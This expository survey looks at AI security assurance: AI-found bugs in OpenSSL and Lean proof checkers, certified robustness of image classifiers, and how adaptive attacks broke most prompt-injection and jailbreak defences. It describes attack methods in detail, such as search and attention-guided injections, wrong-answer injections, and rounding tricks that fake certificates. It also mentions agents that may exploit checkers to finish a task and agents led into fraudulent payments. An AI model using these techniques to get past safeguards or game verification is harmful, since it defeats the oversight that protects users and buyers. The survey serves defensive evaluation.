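In 2026 AI systems searched both kinds of software more thoroughly than people had. OpenSSL, a C library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, has had decades of expert scrutiny. Yet an AI system found all twelve of the new vulnerabilities that its maintainers announced in January, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. One was a buffer overflow that an attacker might be able to exploit remotely.

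Anthropic also reported flaws in seL4. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the company for an audit that strengthened the parts of the kernel without proofs, and mentions no error in the proved code.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more direct test. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in the language Lean and proved it correct. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so that the attacker wouldn't know about them, and set a Claude agent to look for flaws. It ran the program about 106 million times with unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code beneath every Lean program. It also found that a small hostile archive could exhaust the computer's memory, through a part of the program that nobody had verified.

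AI systems have also found faults in the proof checker. A checker must never accept a contradiction, because any statement follows from one. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to make Lean accept one, and Lean (2026) acknowledged this in its release notes. Days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean (2026) confirmed that the disproof relied on another fault in Lean. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

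In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more such faults, which an OpenAI researcher had found with the company's internal models. Nanoda also had one of them. The same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a faulty text-handling function outside the checker's core.

None of this casts much doubt on proofs by honest people, since the three September faults required deliberately constructed input. But a supplier who wants a certificate has a reason to construct such input, or may use an AI agent that does so to finish its task. The assessor should therefore recheck every proof with the latest versions of several independent checkers, so that an attacker would need a separate fault in each or one that they all share.

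### What remains scarce when proofs are cheap

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, according to System Knowledge's *seL4*, or roughly one person-year for every 500 lines of code. AI has made such work much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had taken 24 days to write one for the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof fills about 15,000 pages.

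AI systems are starting to be used to verify software too. Lean (2026) presents the zlib conversion as the work of a general-purpose AI. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate deployed cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, have AI systems write the proofs, and let Lean check them. People still have to make sure that the translation is faithful and the mathematical definitions are right.

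Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to trust in one respect, because mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it states, and the statement fits on one line. Somebody has to write a new statement for each program. A main theorem about the AI-written zlib is, in essence,

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every file x up to a size limit. This is a useful property, but a program that leaves every file unchanged has it too, without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only files that the program itself compressed. An attacker would send a different one, like the hostile archive that the Claude agent found. Other proofs and ordinary tests cover some of this gap, but only because somebody thought to ask for them.

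When proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is getting a good specification. AI can draft one, but someone who knows what the system is for has to decide whether it is the right one. For the email assistant, a department head can read the sentence "every refund has a matching entry in the approvals register" and notice that it doesn't limit the refund to the amount she approved. She can't check a specification of hundreds of pages that way, and nobody has written a specification that defines a misleading summary.

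Gathering evidence about the physical world and about people also remains laborious. No proof can establish that a chip doesn't leak secrets through its emissions, or that only the department head can write to the approvals register, so an assessor has to measure the chip and try to forge an entry in the register.

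## Have robustness certificates for machine-learning models held up?

Most software needs its own specification before anyone can prove it correct. Researchers soon agreed on one specification for all image classifiers, that a small change to an image shouldn't change the label a model gives it. They have proved this property for many models, and other researchers have attacked the results. The theorems have held up, but some programs that apply them and several conclusions that readers drew from them have not.

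### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A person may see no difference between an altered image and the original.

Tests can easily miss such inputs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that reads handwritten digits. An attacker could change each pixel of an "eight" by up to a tenth of the brightness range. A standard attack took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points and found no error, but an exhaustive search then found an altered image that the network read as a "two". Attackers have also broken many defences that were supported only by tests, so some researchers turned to proofs.

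### Randomised smoothing

The best-known proof is for randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into one that comes with a guarantee. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and drowns it out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than R can alter the result of this vote, where

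R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is a lower bound on the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label.
- pB is an upper bound on that probability for any other label.
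- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Moving the image by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by the same amount, so some may cross into the region where the original classifier gives the wrong label. Because the shape of that region is unknown, the proof assumes the worst possible shape, which is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The share of copies with the right label is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, this share falls from 99% to 63% at a distance of 1 and to 50% at 1.16, where the right label is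 no longer guaranteed to win the vote.

The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it covers networks too large to analyse. R can't be increased without knowing more about the classifier, because for any change larger than R, some classifier has the same probabilities but gives the altered image a different label.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it from random copies. The program only has to measure how the classifier behaves under noise it generates itself, so the estimate, unlike a test with sample emails, doesn't depend on predicting what attackers will send. The theorem then turns this average into a statement about every change within the radius.

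The estimate takes a lot of computing. Suppose the certifier accepts a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the radius is about 3.2σ. If 100,000 do, it is about 3.8σ, so ten times the computing makes the radius only about a fifth larger.

### Interval bounds and sensitivity limits

Interval bound propagation gives a guarantee without random sampling. A program starts with a range for each pixel and calculates the range that each layer's outputs could take. Suppose a layer computes 2a − 3b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. If, after the last layer, the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no change within the original pixel ranges can alter the label.

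This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But the ranges can become too wide to prove anything, because the method doesn't account for a and b possibly depending on the same pixels. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep their ranges narrow. In 2018 their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was provably right on about 32% of test images when each pixel could change by 8/255.

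Other researchers limit how sensitive the whole network can be to changes in its input. If moving the input by a distance d moves the scores by at most L × d, the network has a Lipschitz constant of L. The certified radius for an input is m/(L√2), where m is the top score's lead over the next one. They build or train each layer so that L stays small, and computing the certificate then takes a single run of the network.

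*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, points out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that confidently labels a cat as a dog can have a large certified radius for the wrong label.

### Certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Certified accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, has improved considerably since 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled networks with a Lipschitz limit to two billion parameters.

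| ImageNet model | Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| | 3.0 | 29% | 68% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz limit | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

For comparison, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) lists 88.6% ordinary accuracy for a large uncertified classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so their figures could be off by about nine percentage points either way. Hu and colleagues' certificates don't depend on random sampling, but their model loses much more accuracy.

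These radii are also small. A distance of 1 is enough to change a thousand pixel values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. But a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and brightening every value by one level moves the picture a distance of 1.5. Brightening every value by two levels moves it further than the largest radius in the table.

### Attacks from outside the radius

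An attacker doesn't have to stay within the certified radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) presented the Shadow Attack in *Breaking certified defenses*. It makes large changes that people tend to overlook, searching for one that is smooth, treats the three colours alike and barely shifts the overall colour balance, much like a soft shadow. In one example, a smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered photograph and certified a radius of 0.24 for the wrong label, compared with 0.13 for the original photograph.

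That example isn't typical of every setting. On CIFAR-10, altered images had larger average radii than the originals at all four noise levels tested. On ImageNet, the averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level, but the altered images had much smaller average radii at the two higher levels (0.38 compared with 0.61 at one of them). A system that rejected images with small radii would therefore have caught some of the attacks.

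The certificate for the altered photograph was correct, because every image within 0.24 of it gets the same wrong label and the original is further away. The Shadow Attack shows that a large radius does not mean the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. It does not contradict the theorem or the program that applied it. A classifier in use does not have the original for comparison, so its certificate can rule out a successful attack only if the reader already knows that the attacker's change was smaller than the radius.

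*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that certificates can also help attackers. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, no adversarial example lies within that distance, so the attacker can skip that region and take a larger first step. Once he finds a mislabelled image, he computes a certificate for it too. Any move shorter than the certified radius keeps the wrong label, so he can move back towards the original and make the change harder to notice. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and the median change was more than 10% smaller.

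This too contradicts only an inference, namely that publishing a certificate can't make a model less secure. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates highly confidential. Buyers would then find it hard to check them, and an attacker with a copy of the model could still calculate them.

### Errors inside the radius

An adversarial example inside the certified radius is more serious, because it makes the certificate false. Researchers have found such examples. They arose because the implementations round numbers, while the theorems assume exact real arithmetic.

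Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius of unmodified models. They found them for up to 15% of the handwritten digits they tried on a neural network and up to 23% on a simpler linear classifier. For these figures, they measured the size of the change with the rounded arithmetic that ordinary software uses. Under a stricter measure that allows for the rounding, the rates were lower but still above zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. They instead propose calculating with intervals that are certain to contain the exact result.

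A dishonest supplier could exploit rounding much more seriously. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier for single numbers that checks whether its input could be the rounded sum of 210/255 and some noise. It answers yes for practically every noisy copy of 210/255, so smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around that number. But at zero, which is only 0.82 away, it answers yes for less than half of the noisy copies, so the majority answer changes to no.

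Voráček and Hein extended the trick to photographs. One of their classifiers gets a certified radius of 3 for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use this to fake certificates on a test set it has seen, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests. They also offer a corrected procedure that needs almost no extra computation for images. When they applied it to ordinary classifiers, the certificates hardly changed. An assessor can therefore guard against such fraud by running the corrected procedure on images that the supplier hasn't seen.

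Certifiers for networks with a Lipschitz limit had a different fault. Many estimate L with a method that approaches the true value from below, so if they stop too early, L comes out too small and the radius too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit earlier certifiers and wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof. In one of their demonstrations, described by Brau and colleagues, a faulty certifier approved 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance.

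These findings are all consistent with the theorems. An assessor who relies on a robustness certificate has to check both the mathematics and the program that produced the certificate, as with verified software.

### Why distance fails for meaning

For images, distance is a reasonable stand-in for meaning, because a change too small to notice doesn't turn a cat into a dog. In text, one inserted word can reverse the meaning, as when "the department head has approved this refund" becomes "the department head has not approved this refund". A certificate that covered one inserted word would guarantee that the assistant treats both emails alike, when it should treat them differently. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email pairs raise the same difficulty, because one clause can turn an honest email into an attack.

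Large changes can also leave the meaning intact. Translating a forged email into French changes nearly every word, but the attack still works if the assistant reads French. A small radius therefore covers some changes that should affect what the assistant does and leaves out many that shouldn't. If an honest refund email and a forged one have the same text, the distance between them is zero, so no radius can separate them.

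Language models are also technically hard to certify. Most are transformers, which rely on attention. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, because a small change to the input can have an arbitrarily large effect. They know of no transformer with a Lipschitz limit that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of image networks. Smoothing works with transformers that classify images, because it treats the model as a black box, but words have no direct equivalent of noise on pixel values. Researchers have begun to certify other kinds of text classifier against a limited number of edits, such as inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

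### Erase-and-check, SmoothLLM and MELON

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, guards against jailbreaks that append a string of odd-looking text to a forbidden request. Its guarantee covers additions up to a chosen number of tokens. The defence erases the last token and runs a safety filter on what remains, then erases the last two, and so on up to that limit. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the limit is 20 and the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of the versions is the original request. The defence is therefore guaranteed to catch every such attack on a request that the filter would flag without the addition.

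With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues' defence was guaranteed to detect 92% of harmful requests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and it correctly accepted 94% of safe requests. This takes up to 21 filter runs per prompt. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the defence has to try every combination of tokens that could be the attacker's, which takes 20,876 runs for a 50-token prompt with up to three attacker tokens.

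The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request so that the filter doesn't recognise it as harmful. The method also doesn't work against indirect prompt injection. If it erases the attacker's text from an email assistant's input, only the user's harmless request is left, so the filter has nothing to flag.

SmoothLLM, by Alexander Robey and colleagues (2023), applies voting to language models. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Robey and colleagues use the share of characters changed, the number of copies and k to calculate the probability that the vote defeats the attack.

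If each copy independently has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, a majority of 11 copies will defeat it 98.8% of the time. But if each copy has only a 30% chance, the majority will defeat it less than 8% of the time, so voting lowers the chance of stopping it. Machine-generated suffixes are often fragile, and SmoothLLM reduced their success rate to below 1% on several models. It protects much less against persuasive requests in ordinary sentences, which still make sense after a few typos. The guarantee therefore depends on a property of the attack, which the attacker chooses. Even when the defence works, it multiplies the computation needed for each request by the number of copies.

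MELON, by Kaijie Zhu and colleagues (2025), addresses indirect injection, and its title calls it a "provable defense". It runs the agent a second time with a neutral instruction in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from something the agent read, so MELON raises an alarm. The second run roughly doubles the computation.

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) classes MELON as a method that detects injections but doesn't certify any limit on what an attacker can corrupt. An attacker can also look for text that affects the agent only in combination with the user's real request. A forged approval might do this, because the agent may pay the refund only if the user has asked it to handle refunds, in which case MELON's two runs differ. *The Attacker Moves Second* lists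 MELON among the twelve defences it broke, so a buyer would have been wrong to take "provable" to mean that no injection could succeed.

### Counting sources instead of words

Another approach assumes the attacker can write anything, but only in a limited number of places. RobustRAG, by Chong Xiang and colleagues (2024), applies this to systems that look up passages before answering a question. The model reads each passage separately, and a program combines the answers. A corrupted passage can affect only the answer based on it, so the designers can prove a minimum quality for the combined answer as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of passages.

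RobustRAG has to run the model separately on each retrieved passage, and it works poorly when the answer depends on several passages together. Pandey and colleagues point out that it also counts copies of a page as separate passages, so an attacker who republishes one false page often enough can exceed the number of malicious passages the certificate covers.

Their own certifier decides whether an agent may carry out an action such as a payment. Suppose N independent sources name the payee, and the attacker controls at most k of them. The model reads each source in isolation. The certifier accepts a name if at most k sources disagree with it and no other name passes the same test. The true name always passes, because at least N − k sources are honest. A false name can pass only if the k corrupted sources are at least as numerous as the honest ones, so the certifier always reaches the right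 answer when

N > 2k

Tolerating one corrupted source therefore requires at least three sources, and tolerating two requires at least five. With fewer, the certifier can still require all the sources to agree and refer any disagreement to a person. The certifier is then wrong only if the attacker controls every source, but the attacker can block a payment by corrupting just one.

Pandey and colleagues also prove that an agent may safely act only if exactly one action is consistent with the evidence, assuming at most k sources are corrupted. If two actions are possible, a certifier that never makes a wrong payment must refuse both. The two identical refund emails are such a case, so the certifier would refuse to act on either without a trusted record such as the approvals register.

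The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- Nobody can forge a statement from a source he doesn't control.
- The attacker can't alter trusted records, such as the list of approved accounts.
- A trusted reference number ties each document to the right transaction.
- The model reads honest sources correctly.

The last assumption is the weakest, because the same model reads every source. A systematic misreading could corrupt all the votes at once.

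The sources also have to be independent. Pandey and colleagues checked how many sources confirm the origin of each of 450 packages from npm, a public library of software. About 16% seemed to have three: the npm registry, a signed build record and a link in the package's code repository. But GitHub hosts the repository and produces the build record, so an attacker who takes over the repository can forge both. None of the packages had three independent sources. Among 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, at most about 15% had three or more.

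The certifier did well when enough sources existed. Each of five current models handled 80 simulated payments, 54 of which included an injection in one of five sources. Four of the models followed the injection every time. Agents that relied on the models' own proposals made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks, but the certifier approved none. By the 3/n rule, 54 failed attacks per model would still allow a true attack success rate of more than 5%, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the test. The certifier held back at most 4% of honest payments. It also withstood a simulated attacker who fully controlled one source and revised its documents after each refusal, but Pandey and colleagues haven't tested a fully adaptive attacker against live models.

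This certificate covers an injection in any wording, because a tampered document gets only one vote whatever it contains. It suits payments, where a program can compare names, amounts and account numbers across documents, but not the summary of a single email, because there is no second source to compare it with.

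## Have tested defences held up against attackers who adapt?

Most defences against prompt injection have no mathematical proof that they work. Their designers attack them and offer the attacks' low success rate as evidence of security. Other researchers check that evidence with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. They have done this since 2017, first with image classifiers and then with language models, and most of the defences they tested did far worse than their designers had reported.

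### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacked ten detectors meant to notice when somebody has altered an image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen more defences, picked from leading conferences.

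| Study | Tested | Broken | Why the designers' own tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10, one of them with difficulty | The test attacks took no account of the detector |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly | The test attacks relied on gradients that the defence had made useless |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 | The designers ran adaptive attacks that didn't fit their own defence |

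One of the ten detectors caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool the classifier alone. The detector that held up best ran the network thirty times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose label kept changing. To beat it on small photographs, the attacker needed changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them.

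Seven of the nine 2018 defences failed because they made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which small change to each pixel would most increase the network's error. These directions make up the gradient, and most attacks follow it step by step. The seven defences disrupted this calculation, for example by adding a processing step that has no usable gradient. Standard attacks then failed, but Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples by replacing that step with a simple approximation when they calculated the gradient.

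By 2020 nearly all designers were testing against adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But many had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences they studied, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used, built from well-known tools. The designers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. A claim to have tested against adaptive attacks may therefore rest on a weak test.

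### Twelve defences for language models

Milad Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their twelve defences work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt, for instance by marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) or repeating the user's request after it.
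- StruQ, Meta's version of SecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model itself to resist.
- Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences in four ways: following gradients, training a model to attack by rewarding its successes, having a language model search for better versions of promising attack texts, and inviting people to try. Their attack success rates were above 90% against most of the defences.

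The table shows the results of the search attack against eight of these defences in simulated office and travel tasks. The "fixed attack" is the standard injection that comes with those tasks. Meta's SecAlign is itself a model, while the other defences protect Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
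| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Meta's SecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% |

PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it. The results for GPT-5 Mini are an even bigger problem for certification based on a fixed list of attacks. The fixed attack never succeeded against that model, with or without a defence, while the search attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence.

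Other attacks beat the defences that aren't in the table. Circuit Breakers, which guards against jailbreaks, failed in every case. Data Sentinel tests whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading suspicious text. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks. But the trained attacker got past it every time, and the model did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

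People did even better than the search attack. In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, participants faced 29 scenarios that the search attack had also tried. Together they broke all 29, while the search attack broke 69%. The best individual among those who attempted them all broke 75%. The comparison is rough, since hundreds of people could attempt a scenario and the search ran only once, but a real product also faces many attackers.

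Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar designs, in which an injection can't change the agent's plan. Their results therefore provide little evidence about defences that limit what an agent can do.

### Retesting StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign have had more outside scrutiny than most defences. Both use reserved markers to separate instructions from data. StruQ trains the model to ignore instructions in the data, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that follow the user. *SecAlign* (2024) reported attack success rates of 1% and 8% for the strongest injections, and suggested that language models secure against prompt injection might be possible.

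Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, pointed out that the designers had tested mainly with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a particular word. When tested with a wider range of instructions, both defences were vulnerable even to existing attacks. The defended models had also lost much of their general ability. The original tests missed this because they compared answers with a reference model's without checking whether the answers were right.

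In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues kept the original instruction and improved the attack. Earlier attacks searched for text that made the desired output more likely. The new attack first searched for text that drew the model's attention to the injected instruction and away from everything else. Combined with the older method, it broke StruQ in 38 of 40 examples on one model and 31 of 40 on another.

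In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the copies of the model saved during training, which normally only the designer has. The early copies are easy to attack, and text that works on one copy is a good starting point for attacking the next, up to the finished model. Success rates rose from near zero to as high as 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. A real attacker wouldn't have these copies, but could make usable substitutes by blending the original and defended models if both are public.

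An attacker who wants something the designers didn't test can also succeed without adapting. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested injections that asked for a plausible answer containing a harmful or false detail, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. They fixed all the attacks in advance and allowed three per task. Meta's SecAlign followed 3.2% of the usual injections, which ask for something unrelated to the task, but 36.7% of those that asked for a wrong answer. All seven models they tested did worse against the wrong-answer injections. For the email assistant, the equivalent is a summary that reports a £40 refund as £400, and a tester who looks only for unrelated output would miss it.

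### Giving the attacker fifteen turns

Newer models resist the first attempt very well. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against each other as attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker had a memory of its earlier attempts, while the defender started afresh each time, as an assistant might with each email from a stranger.

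| Defender | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Success was still rising when the attempts ran out, so the last column doesn't show the maximum success rate. The averages also hide large differences between attacks. In a follow-up with 60 trials per model, attackers got Opus to reveal a password 38 times, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. But forging a change to a reviewer's scores never worked on Opus and worked 47 times on Gemini. A buyer who chose Opus for its lower average attack success rate would have picked the model that revealed the password most often.

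The defenders had no tools in these tests, and each scenario in the main comparison had only five trials per pair of models. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how to test than about which model is safest.

### Public competitions

Large competitions test models against more human attackers than any laboratory can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, which is a concern for assistants that read emails from other people.

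*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that Gray Swan ran with the big AI companies and two government institutes. It was harder to win because, in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply to the user. Even so, 464 people broke all 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at about the same pace throughout, with no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to find.

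The participants had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They could read the conversation leading up to the injection and knew which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not a forecast of real incidents. But even 0.5% per attempt adds up for an attacker who can send hundreds of emails.

### Automated attackers and what they cost

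Adaptive attacks can now be automated, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that they "cannot be automated" and that a person has to tailor each one. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invented attack algorithms, which beat more than thirty existing ones. Against one open model, the agents' algorithms got answers to up to 80% of forbidden requests about weapons, compared with at most 50% for the older ones. Algorithms that the agents developed on unrelated models also produced prompt injections that worked against Meta's SecAlign. These algorithms need a copy of the target's weights, but other automated attackers need only its replies. One such attacker, in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds, and eventually from Claude Sonnet 4.6 too.

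These attacks are cheap. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. If each query cost 10p, including the model that writes the attack, 110 queries would cost £11. Human attacks can be cheap too. The prizes in Gray Swan's competition totalled $40,000, or less than $5 for each of the 8,648 successes, although most participants were in effect unpaid.

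*Claudini* proposes automated attack research as the minimum for evaluating a defence, and at these prices an assessor can afford it.

### What can be said for tested defences

One tested defence, adversarial training, has a good record. It generates adversarial examples while the classifier is learning and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues attacked a network trained this way and found nothing to contradict its designers' claims. The network still labelled 47% of small photographs correctly when each pixel could change by about 8/255. The best network that Gowal and colleagues certified that year scored about 32% under almost the same limit. A better attack could lower the 47%, whereas the 32% is a minimum that holds against any attack within the limit.

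This success is hard to repeat with prompt injection. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist a defined set of changes, and the trainer can search that set for the worst one at every step. Nobody can define the set of all persuasive emails. StruQ and SecAlign train models on prepared examples. Training against OpenAI's GPT-Red comes closer to adversarial training, but it covers only the injections that GPT-Red finds.

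Some defences also stop many ordinary attacks. In one scenario of Nasr and colleagues' competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. A company that mostly receives clumsy or copied attacks might therefore see far fewer incidents. But the benefit isn't reliable. In another scenario, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with Prompt Guard, perhaps because different people were attacking.

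Even a paragraph of instructions can help against a determined attacker. When Jain and colleagues told the defenders to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it, attackers won 70 of 270 times, down from 110. In the scenario with forged reviewer scores, their wins fell from 13 of 45 to none, though by the 3/n rule, no wins in 45 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of almost 7%. The paragraph made no difference in the password scenario, where attackers won 18 of 45 times with or without it.

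The older studies give fairly good evidence that their results don't come from picking weak defences or leaving failed attacks unpublished. Carlini and Wagner took their detectors from the first seven papers on the subject, Athalye and colleagues took every eligible defence from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs before attacking and reported every result. The evidence is weaker for the twelve language-model defences, which Nasr and colleagues chose to cover a variety of designs. But these include commercial products, and the competitions attacked leading companies' own models. This record doesn't show that every defence fails, because the researchers mostly left out defences with proofs.

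### What a test report has to state

A low attack success rate is evidence of resistance only if the reader knows what the attackers knew, what resources they had, whether they could learn from failed attempts, and who ran the test.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% of the time with MELON's paper and code. An assessor should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the design, because descriptions of defences leak or get published. The assessor should also report whether the attackers in the test had the system prompt, the filters and the model's weights.

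**Budget.** The designers of SecAlign let the attacker add 20 tokens to the injected instruction. Pandya and colleagues tried more, on 40 examples with a small Llama 3 model:

| Tokens the attacker could add | Older gradient attack | Pandya and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% |

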